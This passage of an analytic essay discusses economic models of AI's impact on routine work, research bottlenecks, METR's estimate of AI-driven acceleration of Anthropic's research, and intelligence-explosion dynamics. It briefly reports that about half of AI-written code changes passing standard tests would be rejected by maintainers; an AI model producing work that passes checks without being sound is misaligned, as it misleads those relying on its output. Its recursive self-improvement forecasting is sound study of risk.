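The model also gives different forecasts for the short run and the long run. At first, managers leave routine workers where they are and use AI on unfamiliar questions. Later they reorganise, and AI replaces routine workers completely if its *η* is no more than 1/*q*², which is 25 here. AI could therefore take over all the routine work even if creating new knowledge cost it more than twelve times what it costs a human genius. A year like 2026, with famous problems solved and offices little changed, fits the model's short-run forecast. Such a year would not show that AI will never do much for routine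 work.

Responding to the model in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), the economist Luis Garicano says he thinks the important question is what stays scarce once AI is plentiful. One candidate is well-defined work, because someone has to specify each job, supply the right data, check the result and make it safe to pay for. Suppose a solved problem is worth 1 and AI solves 80 percent of the problems it gets. Firms will hand it any job that costs less than 0.8 to prepare in this way. If a better model solves 95 percent, jobs that cost between 0.8 and 0.95 to prepare become worthwhile too. More ability can therefore expand routine work even where it barely improves each job.

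Garicano also asks whether a person still has to take part. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI was beating radiologists on some tests. Yet in 2025 demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs. A radiologist stayed involved in each case because scans vary more in practice than in tests and somebody has to accept legal responsibility.

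### Intelligence and physical inputs

A smarter controller can reduce waste in a car factory, but it can't make cars without machines. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build a model of the whole economy on this idea. In a simple version, output is

2*IP* / (*I* + *P*),

where *I* is intelligence and *P* is everything physical. If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling *I* raises output by a third. Unlimited *I* only doubles it, because *P* becomes the bottleneck.

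How far output can rise depends on how easily intelligence can replace physical inputs. The formula above has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6 in their main simulations. They took this figure from estimates for machines and workers in American manufacturing, since nobody has measured the elasticity for intelligence. The next table shows output for three elasticities, with intelligence and physical inputs weighted equally and *P* held at 1.

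| Elasticity | Intelligence doubles | Intelligence rises 100-fold | Unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | No limit |

After one doubling, the three economies look almost the same. A forecaster who saw output rise by 40 percent could not tell whether it would level off at twice its starting value or grow 30-fold. Early economic data are therefore a poor way to choose between forecasts of modest change and forecasts of explosive growth.

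The ceiling also depends on physical inputs staying fixed. If AI helps people build factories and robots faster, *P* rises and the ceiling rises with it. That takes time, so Kording and Marinescu's argument is stronger for the next few years than for the next few decades. They also cite a survey from late 2024 in which chatbots saved American workers 1.4 percent of their time on average, but those chatbots were much weaker than the AI of 2026.

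### How much of research AI can do

Benjamin Jones, the economist who proposed the burden of knowledge, applies similar reasoning to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, in which slow tasks hold back the fast ones. About a third of American research spending goes to equipment, materials and buildings, and the rest to people.

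Suppose that machines do a third of a laboratory's work and became infinitely good at everything they do now. Removing that third would speed up research by a factor of 1.5. Spending the money saved on the remaining human tasks would give another factor of 1.5, for a maximum speedup of 1.5², or 2.25. If AI does only half of the machines' share, while microscopes and buildings stay as they are, the maximum is 1.44.

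The limit rises quickly when AI takes over tasks that people do now. If people keep a fraction *h* of their tasks, it becomes

1 / (2*h*/3)².

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Limit on how much research speeds up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

To speed up research tenfold, AI has to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers do, however intelligent it is. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how brilliantly it does a few of them. A computer can already do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly that much.

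These numbers depend on how strongly slow tasks hold back fast ones. Jones takes his value from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study compared teams that differed in their people, not in their machines. The larger numbers in the table also require every other machine in the laboratory to improve without limit, which is implausible for a particle accelerator. They fit pure mathematics much better, since nearly all of the work there is thinking.

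Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, comes close to reversing the claim. In this model AI greatly speeds up routine research, such as running tests and screening compounds, while new insights set the limit. If AI makes the routine part *k* times as fast and a fraction *ν* of the work needs new insight, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (*ν* + (1 − *ν*)/*k*).

If 10 percent of the work needs insight (*ν* = 0.1), making the routine part 10 times as fast speeds up the project 5.3 times, and making it 100 times as fast speeds it up 9.2 times. The speedup can't exceed 10 times, however fast the routine part becomes. Liang notes that this matches Amodei's guess that AI could fit a century of biology into about a decade. The match only weakly supports either of them, because the 10 percent is only an illustration, and the limit would be 100 times if 1 percent of the work needed insight.

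Liang's reason for thinking that insights are a bottleneck is better than the number. An insight often depends on what the previous one revealed, so a million copies of an AI can't work on them all at once. But Liang accepts that a faster-thinking AI would have each insight sooner. If Amodei is right that AI will think at least 10 times as fast as people, the 10 percent shrinks to 1 percent, and laboratory experiments probably become the limit instead.

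The mathematical results of 2026 fit Liang's account only in part. The Riemann proof fits fairly well, since Alpöge supplied an early idea and Claude did most of the rest. The results that OpenAI's model produced from a single prompt fit badly. They don't refute the account, because Liang had allowed for exceptions in fields where a computer can check the answer, but they do narrow the range of work it explains.

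Under this model, AI could also be strategically dangerous without making discoveries. Liang expects AI to be "terrifyingly effective" at using what people already know, for example in hacking, even if it is mediocre at finding anything new. If so, a country could gain a sudden advantage from vast amounts of routine work, and forecasters who watched only for breakthroughs would miss it.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

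Bottlenecks matter most in AI research itself, because better AI could build still better AI. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

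Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's index of test results was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would make 1.9 too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without it.

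Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) also notes that METR has close ties to the industry and that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. METR says Anthropic didn't pay it, though it did get free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's own public claim was more modest. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same document. This is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't exaggerating for investors.

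The amount of code is a poor measure of speed. METR's *Notes* include Anthropic's figure that its staff add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Suppose that writing code used to take half of a researcher's time and now goes eight times as fast. The researcher then works

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

times as fast overall. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, argues from standard economic assumptions that the true figure for individual researchers is probably above two. Some of the remaining work has also become a bottleneck. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's output now depends on how fast people can review code.

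Asking researchers how much AI helps them isn't reliable either. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey, partly because people are bad at judging this. In a 2025 trial that Liang describes, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. AI has improved so much since then that the 19 percent figure is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much it helps.

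### Could the speed-up feed itself?

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes a *software feedback loop* in which AI improves the algorithms and data behind the next model, which is then better at improving them again. As with computer chips, whether progress accelerates depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. If each doubling of AI's ability makes further progress 30 percent harder, the improved AI has to increase effective research effort by at least 30 percent to keep up the pace. Progress accelerates if the increase is larger, but if it is smaller, progress slows unless companies also add more computers or people.

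*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also from Forethought, shows that how long each loop takes is crucial. If each generation of AI is twice as good as the last and takes half as long to produce, starting at 12 months, the times are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. They never add up to more than 24 months, so in theory ability becomes infinite in two years. If the times fall more slowly, as 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on, there are 83 generations in about five years, but ability never becomes infinite.

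Companies have to train and test each model, so the time per generation can't fall to zero. This rules out infinite growth but still allows very fast growth. If each generation takes at least a month, ability can double every month, which is more than a 4,000-fold increase in a year.

The futurist Ramez Naam is sceptical that anything like this will happen soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. For example, if a gain of 100 points in AI's ability led to a further gain of 20, then 4, and so on, the total would be only 125. If the loop were five times as strong, each gain would lead to another of equal size, and the gains would never stop. Naam also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to avoid slowing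 down. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise thinks that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a sudden takeoff.

Naam wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's estimate, published in November, weakens that argument but doesn't refute the calculation. A company can double its pace once, when AI takes over most of the coding, and then continue at the new pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, instead reads METR as having found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. One doubling is too little data to extrapolate from, especially when the true multiple could be 1.3 or 3. Naam admits that he could be wrong too, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

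### Economic growth and strategic surprise

Slow economic growth is weak evidence that AI isn't dangerous, because a strategic project can be a tiny part of an economy. The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion, well under 1 percent of what the United States produced during those years, and nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from the country's economic statistics.

To see how weak the evidence is, suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that AI will produce a strategic leap within five years. Growth this year would probably be slow either way, say with a chance of 80 percent if the leap is coming and 90 percent if it isn't. After a year of slow growth, the forecaster's estimate should be

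(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09.

It has fallen by only one percentage point.

This reasoning doesn't apply to every kind of leap. Aschenbrenner expects AI to win wars partly through robot factories, and a country would need many of them. Industrial output, electricity use and machine-tool orders would all rise before the country had its weapons. If they don't rise, that is good evidence against his forecast, though not against forecasts of an attack that uses only software.

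Conversely, a great discovery is weak evidence that rapid economic growth will follow. Kording and Marinescu point out that information technology added no more than one percentage point to annual growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computers improved exponentially. Jones thinks AI faces bottlenecks both within each research field and in the economy, where slowly improving industries hold back the rest. AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its developers a Nobel Prize but hasn't by itself made drug development much faster.

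A breakthrough still deserves some weight in forecasts, because the same model that proves theorems also writes software and does office work. The breakthrough should raise our expectations most for work that a computer can check. A modest increase in growth can also be important. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times what they are today.

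### Forecasting field by field

A single forecast for "science" or "the economy" averages over fields that AI will probably affect very differently. It is better to ask, for each field, how easily people can check answers, how long experiments take and what physical inputs the work needs. The forecasts in this table are rough judgements based on those questions.

| Field | Checking | Time per experiment | Physical inputs | Reasonable forecast |
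|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | A computer can check proofs | None | Computers | Very fast progress |
| Software | Tests catch many errors | Minutes to days | Computers | Fast, except where people must judge the result |
| AI research | Benchmarks measure part of it | Up to months for large models | Chips and electricity | Faster, but dependent on chips and training time |
| Drug development | Only trials can settle it | Years | Laboratories and patients | Slower gains, mostly from better candidates |
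| Road haulage | Easy to see if goods arrive | Hours | Lorries and roads | Little change until machines can drive |

Work that passes an automatic check isn't always useful. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard set of tests. Fields with good tests should still advance faster than fields without them, but by less than the test scores imply.

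AI could increase the number of new drugs much more than it speeds up the development of each one. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, seven of them spent on trials. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut the total to seven years, making development only 1.4 times as fast. But if it also chose better drugs, so that 30 percent passed their trials instead of 10 percent, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines. Even then, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic accepts that no AI can learn how decades of use affect patients without waiting decades.

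### What should change a forecaster's mind

The most useful evidence about routine work would come from companies that have already reorganised around AI. If such a company switches to a more capable model, changes nothing else and gets much more done, the claim that extra ability adds little to routine work is wrong for that kind of job. If several new generations of models make no difference to how much it gets done, the claim becomes much more plausible.

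People forecasting AI's effect on discovery should watch fields where computers cannot check the results. If AI produced a run of important results in experimental biology or materials science, and other laboratories confirmed them, that would suggest that checking limits discovery less than it appeared to in 2026. Several more years of AI solving mathematical problems without producing such results would support Jones's emphasis on the range of tasks.

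For AI research, the trend matters more than the present figure. If METR's estimate rose from 2 to 3 and then 4 without a matching increase in computers and staff, and other companies' models showed the same pattern, Naam's estimate of the loop would look far too low. If it stayed near 2 while AI took over more of the work, the remaining human tasks or the supply of chips would probably be the limit. The time between generations is also useful evidence, though companies can change it for commercial reasons. More published evidence would help too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

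A strategic leap is the hardest of these to predict, because a government that expected one would hide it. Outsiders can observe how far rivals lag behind the leading models, how quickly the owners of important systems repair known flaws, and whether anyone is building factories for new weapons. A growing lead should worry a forecaster more than another theorem proved by AI. If rivals keep catching up within months and defenders repair flaws faster each year, the chance of a lasting advantage falls, even if the models improve faster than expected.
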